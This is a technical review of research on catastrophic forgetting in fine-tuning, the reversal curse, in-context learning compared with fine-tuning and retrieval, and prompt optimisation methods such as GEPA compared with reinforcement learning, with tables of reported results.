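Two recent studies followed models during training, and both found that the models quickly lost access to knowledge, then slowly lost the knowledge itself. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught small models an artificial language with several ways to write each symbol, then trained them further on text that used only half of those forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms. But when those forms appeared in a prompt, the models still represented them correctly and used them to predict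 what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. A model that first learned two languages and then trained on one showed a similar pattern.

Halving the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, roughly doubled the time before the models stopped using the old forms, but quadrupled the time before they stopped understanding them. This helps explain why fine-tuning with a low learning rate can teach a new behaviour without erasing much.

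Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model recovered some forgotten facts without seeing them again. They trained the model on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details resembled only those in group B. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. Recall of group A then slowly declined. When the new facts resembled both groups, recall declined steadily with no recovery.

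The researchers traced the collapse to a shift of the model's internal representations in a common direction, which favoured the new answers but left the old facts in much the same positions relative to one another. Removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts in an ordinary pretrained language model. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes some forgetting to a loss of "task alignment" rather than knowledge, and reduces it by freezing part of the model during training.

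These results suggest that Kotha and colleagues' explanation holds early in training but not indefinitely. They come largely from small models and artificial data, so they can't show how much of the forgetting in a widely used model is permanent.

### Training on the model's own answers

If forgetting happens because training pulls a model towards unfamiliar answers, one remedy is to train it on its own answers. Training is called on-policy when the examples come from the current version of the model, as they usually do in RL. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the source of the examples mattered more for preventing forgetting than RL's ability to learn from mistakes. Training a model only on its own correct answers protected old abilities about as well as GRPO, an RL method that also learns from wrong answers.

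The next table shows Chen and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures are percentage points, and a negative loss means the model improved on the other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
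| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO improved instruction following by about 7 points less than SFT, but it did much better on the arithmetic puzzle. It also needs a way to score answers, and it takes more computing power because the model generates new answers throughout training. If the model almost never produces a good answer, it learns little.

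An option that needs less compute is to generate the answers once, before training, and use the correct ones for SFT. A 1-billion-weight Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points elsewhere, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, and its KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1. The worked example would predict much less forgetting, because there this method would keep A and B in their original proportions. One likely reason for the difference is that the model trained repeatedly on a small, fixed sample of answers and moved further than the underlying proportions required. When Chen and colleagues generated fresh answers before each pass through the questions, two Qwen models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

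Developers often have good example answers but no automatic way to score new ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an example in a model's prompt, then used the model's predictions to train the same model without the example in its prompt. This gave higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

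Findings conflict on a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance between learning and forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. They attribute this partly to the model amplifying its own quirks when it acts as its own teacher. For robot-control models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that on-policy RL was not enough by itself, and a large pretrained model and LoRA also mattered. Training on a model's own outputs is therefore a good starting point, but it is not guaranteed to prevent forgetting.

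### Replaying old material

Another remedy, called replay, is to mix old training data into the new training. Developers of open models rarely publish their original training data, but a language model can write a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a 1-billion-weight Llama model only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but the penalty almost eliminated the drop.

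The penalty worked equally well with text from another developer's training data. But simply training the model to predict that text made it forget more than ordinary fine-tuning did, perhaps because the text was itself new material to learn.

Replay adds computation to each step, but it also allows a higher learning rate, which reduces the number of steps. A more serious problem arises when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 6 million weights, on about 17,000 tokens per weight. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and with a strong penalty, small models trained for this long never reached the target for the new language. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so this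 limit could matter in practice.

Replay has also worked at a larger scale. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) had a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model write 100,000 instructions, then collected answers from that model and two others, including GPT-4. They trained the Llama model on a mixture of 83% generated data and 17% medical questions. Its average on four general benchmarks was 39.21, compared with 39.00 before training. When public instruction datasets replaced the generated data, the average fell to between 35.91 and 38.81. But the main results include neither medical scores nor a model trained without replay, so we can't tell how much replay reduced performance on the new task or how much forgetting it prevented.

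### Changing how training updates the weights

A smaller learning rate reduces forgetting, but the model may then fail to learn the new task. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, vary the rate during training instead. Their method, FINCH, uses the training loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the example answers. They show that, under certain assumptions, the damage from one small training step can't exceed an amount roughly proportional to:

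learning rate × √loss

FINCH therefore sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the recent loss, up to a maximum. When the loss is 4, the rate is half what it would be at a loss of 1. The weights change in small steps early on, when the model's answers are furthest from the examples, and in larger steps later.

In one test, the researchers taught two models facts about invented authors. The table gives the models' accuracy on questions about these authors and their average change, in points, on four general benchmarks.

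| Method | Qwen3 (4 billion): accuracy on new facts | Qwen3: change elsewhere | Llama 3 (8 billion): accuracy on new facts | Llama 3: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT with a small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

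FINCH learned as much as ordinary SFT with far less forgetting. Over three tasks and both models, it reduced the total of these average losses from 61.9 points to 3.9. Some individual losses were larger than the averages show. Llama 3, for example, still lost 4.2 points on a test of common sense. The Qwen model's stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether it was right, though the decline was smaller than with ordinary SFT.

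LoRA reduces forgetting less dependably. In the table, it lost only about a point of new-task accuracy but prevented less than half of the forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that in a model with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. It did better in Abro and Tahir's experiments, avoiding about 86% of the damage from full fine-tuning and keeping 95% of the new-task score. However, it missed nearly all of the unplanned improvements that full fine-tuning produced on other tests.

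### Repairing a model after training

Developers can also try to reverse forgetting after fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and break the result into components. They assume that the large components contain the new skill and the small ones are mostly noise from training, so they delete the small ones. This takes minutes and needs no data, but it requires the original weights.

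On average, the repair recovered 81% of the lost performance while keeping 97% of the score on the new task and 73% of the unplanned improvements. In the most extreme case, medical training had cut a Qwen model's score on grade-school maths from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered about 88% of that loss.

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is simpler. In the same experiments, it recovered 76% of the losses and kept 97.5% of the new-task score, but only 56% of the unplanned improvements. It did much worse in Prashant and colleagues' experiments, where it caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT in both models that had learned about the invented authors. They chose each method's settings by its new-task score, which may have disadvantaged averaging. Harmon and colleagues also had little success merging fine-tuned models with the models they were fine-tuned from.

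The added network that Tang and colleagues use for repair acts mainly on general prompts, so it lowers performance on the new task even less, keeping 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score in their main test. A second network can produce the repair for a newly fine-tuned model from that model's activations on 150 general prompts, but only after developers have trained repairs for other models fine-tuned from the same parent. The repair also has to run for every token the model generates.

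## Do models generalise better from their context than from fine-tuning?

Models usually generalise better from their context than from fine-tuning when a question depends on something that new facts imply but don't state. A model can reason about a fact in its prompt, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same fact mostly teaches the model to reproduce it in the form it saw. When a model has to learn a pattern from many examples, context has no such advantage and fine-tuning often does better. Fine-tuning can also match or beat context on implied facts if developers add the implications to the training text.

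### The reversal curse

The best-known example of fine-tuning failing to generalise is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. A person who read this in a sentence beginning with her name could also say who directed the film, but GPT-3 could not. When the training sentences put the name first, the largest version gave the right description for a name in 50.0% of tests, but never the right name for a description. When they put the description first, it gave the right name in 96.7% of tests and the right description in 0.1%.

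The model also gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. The researchers tried 30 rewordings of every fact, extra facts that appeared in both orders, a larger dataset and other models, but none of these helped. They also trained a soft prompt for a 7-billion-weight Llama model without changing its weights, and it still failed. The cause therefore seems to be learning facts through gradient training, whether or not the training changes the weights. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

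Pretraining may have the same effect. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training data stated the parent-child relationship in each order, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

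A fair test also needs a valid reversal, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always produce one. "Alice is Bob's mother" implies that Bob is Alice's child, not that Bob is Alice's mother.

### The same facts in the prompt and in training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented documents or put the same documents in its prompt. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to right and wrong answers. Most of the material used nonsense words, so the model couldn't rely on facts from its earlier training.

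| Test | What the model read | What it had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | A name, then a description | The name from the description | Context nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Nonsense reversals | Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp | Context ahead by less |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp; all troff are glon | All troff are yomp | Context well ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
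| Reversals and syllogisms in a hierarchy | Articles about 110 linked categories | A reversed fact, or one that combines two others | Context ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
| Held-out categories | Only which larger category something belongs to | Everything that follows from this | Context barely ahead, both weak |

The near-zero score on celebrity reversals is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, since the model chose between one correct name and three wrong ones. Fine-tuning had taught it to favour names that came at the end of training sentences, and it chose these regardless of the description. The score therefore reflects this bias as well as missing knowledge.

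When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did much worse at reversing facts in its prompt. They attribute this to the model's difficulty using a long prompt full of unfamiliar words. If so, the experiments may understate how much context helps with realistic material.

The hierarchy copied real relationships between animals, objects and their properties, but used made-up names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Fine-tuning did better on reversals here than it had with isolated facts, probably because the model could use related facts as clues. For example, a model that learns that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds without reversing a sentence about birds. Held-out categories were much harder. In these cases, the model might learn only that gruds are abmes and have to work out that gruds are warm-blooded because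 abmes are.

The advantage of context also depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, did worse from context than from fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The researchers tested only Gemini models, though earlier studies of other models had already found both the reversal curse and successful reversal in context.

### Why a model can repeat a fact without being able to use it

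Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught", but it gives the model no practice at producing "Plato" when someone asks who taught Aristotle. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can reverse it using its general skill at answering questions about a text. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that this applies to much more than reversals, and that training stores what a text says in a form that suits the current task but often doesn't suit a different task later.

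They showed this with small models that learned to use codebooks, which are lists matching each symbol to a code. The models could recite a codebook, and they could encode a message when the codebook was in the prompt. But they failed to encode messages from memory when this required entries they had seen in the list but never practised using.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain the reversal curse mathematically for a simplified one-layer model. If the model learns the husbands of 100 women, training strengthens the weights that lead from each woman to her husband. Under the researchers' assumptions, the weights for the reverse direction still give all 100 women exactly the same logit when someone asks for the wife of one of the husbands, so the model can only guess.

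They also proved that adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" breaks the tie in favour of the right answer. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which weights training produces. In a pretrained model with 1 billion weights, adding them raised accuracy on reversals from near zero to up to 50%.

Another approach is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that a 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 scored near zero on reversals after ordinary training. Training it to restore hidden words raised its accuracy to 45.0% on the invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense comparisons. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the name that the test would ask for.

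Even when this training worked, the model doesn't seem to have learned that the two directions express one fact. The model's activations for a fact and for its reversal were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The training had apparently added a second memory for the reversed question, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between the fact and its reversal.

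### Fine-tuning on inferences drawn in context

If a model can draw the right conclusions from its prompt, developers can save those conclusions and train on them. Lampinen and colleagues asked a language model to reword and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole training set, pointed to one document, and asked for everything that followed from it. They then fine-tuned Gemini on both the original documents and the new text. On the celebrity reversals, this worked nearly as well as putting the original documents in the prompt, and it worked better on several other tests, including the nonsense reversals and syllogisms.

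The main reason is that the statement is reversed before the test. Once the training text contains "glon are less dangerous than femp", the fine-tuned model only needs to recall it. A model working from context has to find the original sentence among hundreds of others and reverse it while choosing an answer. Producing the extra training text also takes more computation, so the two methods share the same source material but don't use the same amount of computation.

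Two other features of the experiments may have favoured fine-tuning. Repeated training could have made the nonsense words more familiar to the model. For the largest datasets, the researchers also put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts confused the model. Some facts appeared in more than one document, but the selection may still have left out a few that the model needed.

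In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar gap between context and plain fine-tuning, and a similar way to narrow it. They invented 75 news items and wrote 375 questions about their consequences. For example, one item defined "addiplication" as (x + y) × y, and the models had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights usually answered well when the item was in the prompt, but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

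To improve fine-tuning, Park and colleagues had the model write questions about each news item and answer them with the item in its context. They then trained it on the questions and answers alone. In the larger models, this nearly closed the gap in maths and coding, though it helped less with other kinds of news. Training on reworded versions of the news was much less effective.

The layout of the training text strongly affected how much the model learned. When the researchers put the news item before each question and answer, the model learned almost nothing. It could already work out the answer from the item, so there was little error for training to correct. Lampinen and colleagues saw a milder version of this, and found that their added inferences worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. Textbooks often define a term and then use it for pages, so training on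 whole chapters may teach a model less than their content suggests.

Fine-tuning on new facts can also interfere with learning from context. In many of Park and colleagues' training runs, the model got better at answering questions about new facts from memory but worse at answering the same questions with those facts in its prompt. Longer training often reversed this decline.

### A case where fine-tuning does better

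The results look different when models have to learn a pattern. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, invented languages that had grammar but no meaning. In one language, a certain block could be either 3 1 or 1 2 3, and higher-level rules arranged such blocks into long strings. The models saw up to 1,024 valid strings, either through fine-tuning or in a prompt with no instructions, where context length could lower the limit.

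To test a model, the researchers compared valid new strings with near misses that differed by a single edit. The score was the chance that the model assigned a higher per-token probability to a random valid string than to a random near miss, so 0.5 was no better than guessing and 1 was perfect.

After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Fine-tuning was also usually better when both methods used the same number of strings, and its lead tended to grow with that number. Three models with about 7 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 2 families, did almost as well from context as from fine-tuning.

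Ghosh and colleagues tested out-of-distribution generalisation by changing one to five of the grammar's rules and giving the models no further examples. Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

They also tried a standard natural-language test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning did better, both on the kinds of text used in the examples and on other kinds. But the test dates from 2018, so some models may have seen it in pretraining.

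### Why do these results disagree?

The two groups meant different things by generalisation. In the experiments on invented facts, the correct answer followed logically from what the model had read. In the formal-language experiments, nothing in the examples implied the altered rules. The first alteration changed 1 2 3 to 1 3 2, and a model that had learned the original language perfectly could reasonably treat that as a mistake. The tie shows that neither method made the models more tolerant of altered grammar, which is different from drawing conclusions from what they had read.

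The number of relevant examples also differed. Each invented fact stood largely alone, and repeating it would not show the model its reverse. Every string in a formal language gives evidence about the same few rules, which suits gradual training. Lampinen and colleagues saw signs of this in a small experiment where Gemini had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With few examples, Gemini did better when they were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples changed the in-context results little but steadily improved the fine-tuned results.

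The choice of models probably contributed too. Gemini 1.5 Flash was instruction-tuned and could handle very long prompts, whereas Ghosh and colleagues used base models, some of them old, whose ability to learn from context varied widely. A Qwen model's performance from context also dropped sharply when the same grammar used tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, while fine-tuning was much less affected.

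These differences make the findings compatible. Context is better for reasoning about a few new facts, while fine-tuning is better for learning a regular pattern from many examples. Nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same models, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from the models.

### How a prompt can reveal the task

One explanation of in-context learning is that examples mainly help a model work out which task it faces. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They propose that a model behaves as if it weighs up the tasks it met in pretraining:

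P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

By Bayes' rule, each task's probability depends on how common it was to begin with and how well it fits the examples:

P(task | examples) is proportional to P(task) × P(examples | task)

Suppose a prompt pairs Peru with Lima and Australia with Canberra, then asks about Brazil. The task could be to name either the capital or the largest city. Before any examples, the model gives the capital a probability of 0.3 and the largest city 0.7. Lima is both, so it changes nothing. If the model would write "Canberra" with probability 0.9 when naming capitals and 0.01 when naming largest cities, the new probability that the task is to name capitals is:

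(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.97

The model now answers Brasília rather than São Paulo, though it has learned nothing new about Brazil and its weights haven't changed. Kotha and colleagues explain forgetting in the same way, except that in their account fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of the tasks.

If this account is right, a few examples should be enough for a familiar task, and they may help even if some are wrong. Min and colleagues (2022) found that giving examples random labels often lowered accuracy only slightly, presumably because the examples still showed what kind of question and answer to expect. Models should also do worse with unfamiliar material, which fits the weak results with nonsense names and rare tokens. The account may also explain why models can reverse a fact in their prompt. The prompt makes it clear that the task is to answer from a text, and models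 had a lot of practice at that in pretraining.

Taken strictly, the account implies that examples can't teach a task to which pretraining gave no probability. But Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models were better at following examples with systematically swapped labels, such as a positive review labelled "negative". Ghosh and colleagues' models also learned something about an invented grammar from the prompt. The account could still hold if these tasks are new combinations of familiar patterns, but if any new task can count as such a combination, the account no longer makes clear predictions about what a prompt can't teach. Researchers therefore often distinguish recognising a known task from learning a new one, and in-context learning seems to involve both.

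### Can a prompt replace instruction tuning?

If base models can already answer as a helpful assistant would, a prompt might be enough to bring out that behaviour. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In most positions, both gave the highest probability to the same next token. Many of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings.

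They then wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and as few as three example conversations in a careful, friendly style. The examples are the same for every question. When judged mainly by GPT-4 on the researchers' own set of 1,000 questions, strong base models using URIAL matched or beat some of their instruction-tuned counterparts.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL generally fell short of instruction tuning on established tests of conversation, especially with stronger base models. Choosing the prompt's examples carefully helped, but adding more didn't reliably do so. A possible reason, on the Bayesian account, is that extra examples add little once the model has recognised the task.

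Commercial instruction tuning uses far more data than a three-example prompt, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same small sets of examples. When the examples were good, the two methods did about equally well on the first question in a conversation, but the fine-tuned models did better as the conversation continued. A prompt is therefore a reasonable substitute for fine-tuning when a developer has only a few examples and expects short exchanges. Automatically searching for better wording can improve the prompt further.

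### Retrieval or fine-tuning for new facts

Developers often need a model to answer questions about events after its pretraining. They can fine-tune it on the new material or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on events from 2024. It tested three older models, each with 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions that required combining several pieces of information. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

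| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned on articles | Retrieved passages | Fine-tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on the articles themselves barely helped, while retrieval more than doubled every score. Fine-tuning on questions and answers did best, but it had a large advantage. Yang and colleagues generated the training and test questions from the same short passages, using a different language model for each set, so training could have covered many of the facts in the test. It also gave the model practice at the multiple-choice format, whereas the models using retrieval saw only three worked examples. The result shows that question-and-answer training can be very effective when developers know what users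 will ask, but not that it generalises better than retrieval.

Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 to test how widely a model could apply new facts. They asked a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. For retrieval, they always supplied the correct article, so those results assume perfect search.

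| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

Here fine-tuning on questions and answers did worse than retrieval, especially on the indirect questions. Self-distillation did almost as well as retrieval, this time with the source material in the prompt instead of an example answer. Like fine-tuning on saved inferences, it transfers what the model can do in context into the weights.

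Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model already learns from context. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion weights and by 7 points with 14 billion. The trained models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no such text.

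Retrieval depends on the same skill. When Lampinen and colleagues put the right document in the prompt, the small models in *Latent learning* reversed facts very well, but only if their training had included texts that stated both a fact and its reverse. Without such texts, accuracy was about 12%, even with the right document.

Large pretrained models have far more practice at using a prompt, but they can still struggle with unfamiliar material. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 realistic tasks that require a model to learn something new from the supplied context and apply it. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original comparison, solved 23.7% of them. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that a model given the right information won't necessarily use it correctly.

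## Can improved prompts and stored lessons replace reinforcement learning?

Improved prompts and stored lessons can replace a modest amount of reinforcement learning (RL) when a model mostly needs better instructions. They have not matched RL when a model needs a large gain in skill, such as when a 32-billion-parameter model learns to solve competition maths by writing code. Their benefits usually carry over to new questions of the same kind, but are often smaller than the scores recorded during the search for better prompts and lessons suggest. They don't always help with a different model or task.

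These methods learn by trial and error, as RL does, but they change text in the prompt instead of the model's weights. A person can read, edit or delete that text.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that rewrites prompts in the light of a model's mistakes. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA can work on a system with several prompts, such as one for writing a search query and another for summarising the results. It starts with very short prompts and repeats four steps:

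1. Choose a version of the system from a pool and run it on three practice tasks.
2. Collect the full text of each attempt, its score and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
3. Give all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks. If it scores better, test it on a larger validation set and add it to the pool.

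When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average score on the validation set.

One of the test tasks was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query using the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version included an instruction to target the information that was still missing. For example, if the question was about the population of a region and the first search had found only a parish within it, the query should name the region.

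In step 1, GEPA chooses from a Pareto frontier, which keeps any version that does best on at least one validation task. Suppose prompt A scores 80, 70 and 30 on three tasks, B scores 70, 60 and 20, and C scores 20, 20 and 100. GEPA keeps A, which leads on two tasks, and C, which leads on one. It drops B, even though B has a higher average than C, because A beats B on every task. GEPA then picks A twice as often as C. This lets it keep developing unusual but useful ideas. With Qwen3 (8 billion weights), GEPA's average gain on four tasks was 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always worked on the version with the best average.

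### Is GEPA better than reinforcement learning?

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks and only one model, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. GRPO ran for 500 steps and 24,000 attempts on each task and trained LoRA adapters instead of the full weights.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
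| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

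GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average and led by up to 19 points, which is rounded to 20% in the paper's summary. Nearly all of the average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to write good search queries. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead was less than a point, and GRPO scored clearly higher on one of them, AIME.

The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer" attempts counts only the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best IFBench prompt, compared with GRPO's 24,000. GEPA's whole search on that task took 3,593 attempts, about 7 times fewer than GRPO, and across the six tasks it used about 6 times fewer on average.

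The amount of RL was small by current standards. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects using GRPO run up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. An older prompt optimiser, MIPROv2, averaged 47.8, only a point below GRPO, so either the tasks suited prompting or the model could have improved much more with further GRPO training. The researchers also tried training all of the model's weights, but only on a shorter version of HoVer, where GEPA kept a similar lead. On GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, but there is no RL result for comparison.

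GEPA also received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, its feedback listed the documents that the system still had to find, whereas GRPO learned only from a score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such feedback by using GEPA to improve a GPT-5.4 agent that researches a question and writes a report with citations. When GEPA received separate comments on broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims, the agent's score on new topics rose by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GEPA received a single number instead, the score fell by 0.021. Each figure averages only two runs, but the difference suggests that much of GEPA's efficiency comes from detailed feedback.

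*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing prompting with RL. Prompting may succeed after few attempts because it uses richer feedback, and RL may do better because it finds behaviour that the prompt search missed. The paper also cites a later comparison by Chang and Chen (2026), in which a simpler prompt search was competitive but GRPO did better on some tasks.

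### Turning successes and failures into lessons

GRPO judges each attempt against others at the same question. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps that comparison but expresses the result in words. The method starts with an empty library of lessons and runs a frozen model several times on each practice question. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the model summarises each attempt, explains why the successful ones did better and writes a short lesson, such as to check a geometric answer against every condition in the question. The model then adds, rewrites or deletes lessons in the library, or leaves it unchanged. The library goes into the prompt for the next round.

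The maths experiment used 100 practice problems, with five attempts per problem in each of three rounds. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and accuracy was averaged over 32 attempts at each. The main model was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights and could run code. Its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems.

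The practice itself seems to matter. When DeepSeek wrote the same number of lessons without attempting any problems, its accuracy was 79.8% and 67.3%, slightly worse than with no lessons. When it made only one attempt at each practice problem, and so couldn't compare a success with a failure, its accuracy was 80.4% and 69.3%. The practice problems and AIME are both maths, so the results show learning that extends to new problems in the same subject, although Cai and colleagues describe AIME as out-of-domain.

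The next table compares the method with RL. Every model could run code.

| Starting model | Method | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671 billion weights) | Training-Free GRPO | 80.0% → 82.7% | 67.9% → 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | Training-Free GRPO | 13.5% → 14.9% | 9.6% → 11.4% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion), extended reasoning off | Training-Free GRPO | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% |
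| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | RL (ReTool) | 29.6% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | RL (AFM) | 29.6% → 66.7% | 23.1% → 59.8% |

DeepSeek beat both RL-trained models with or without the lessons. Among models with 32 billion weights and similar starting scores, lessons added about 4 points on the 2024 problems and RL added about 37. The comparison isn't exact, because the RL projects typically used thousands of examples and started from an older Qwen model. Lessons from thousands of problems might have helped more, though a prompt can hold only a limited number. Even so, the results support choosing a stronger model over training a weaker one, but they don't show that a library of lessons can replace RL.

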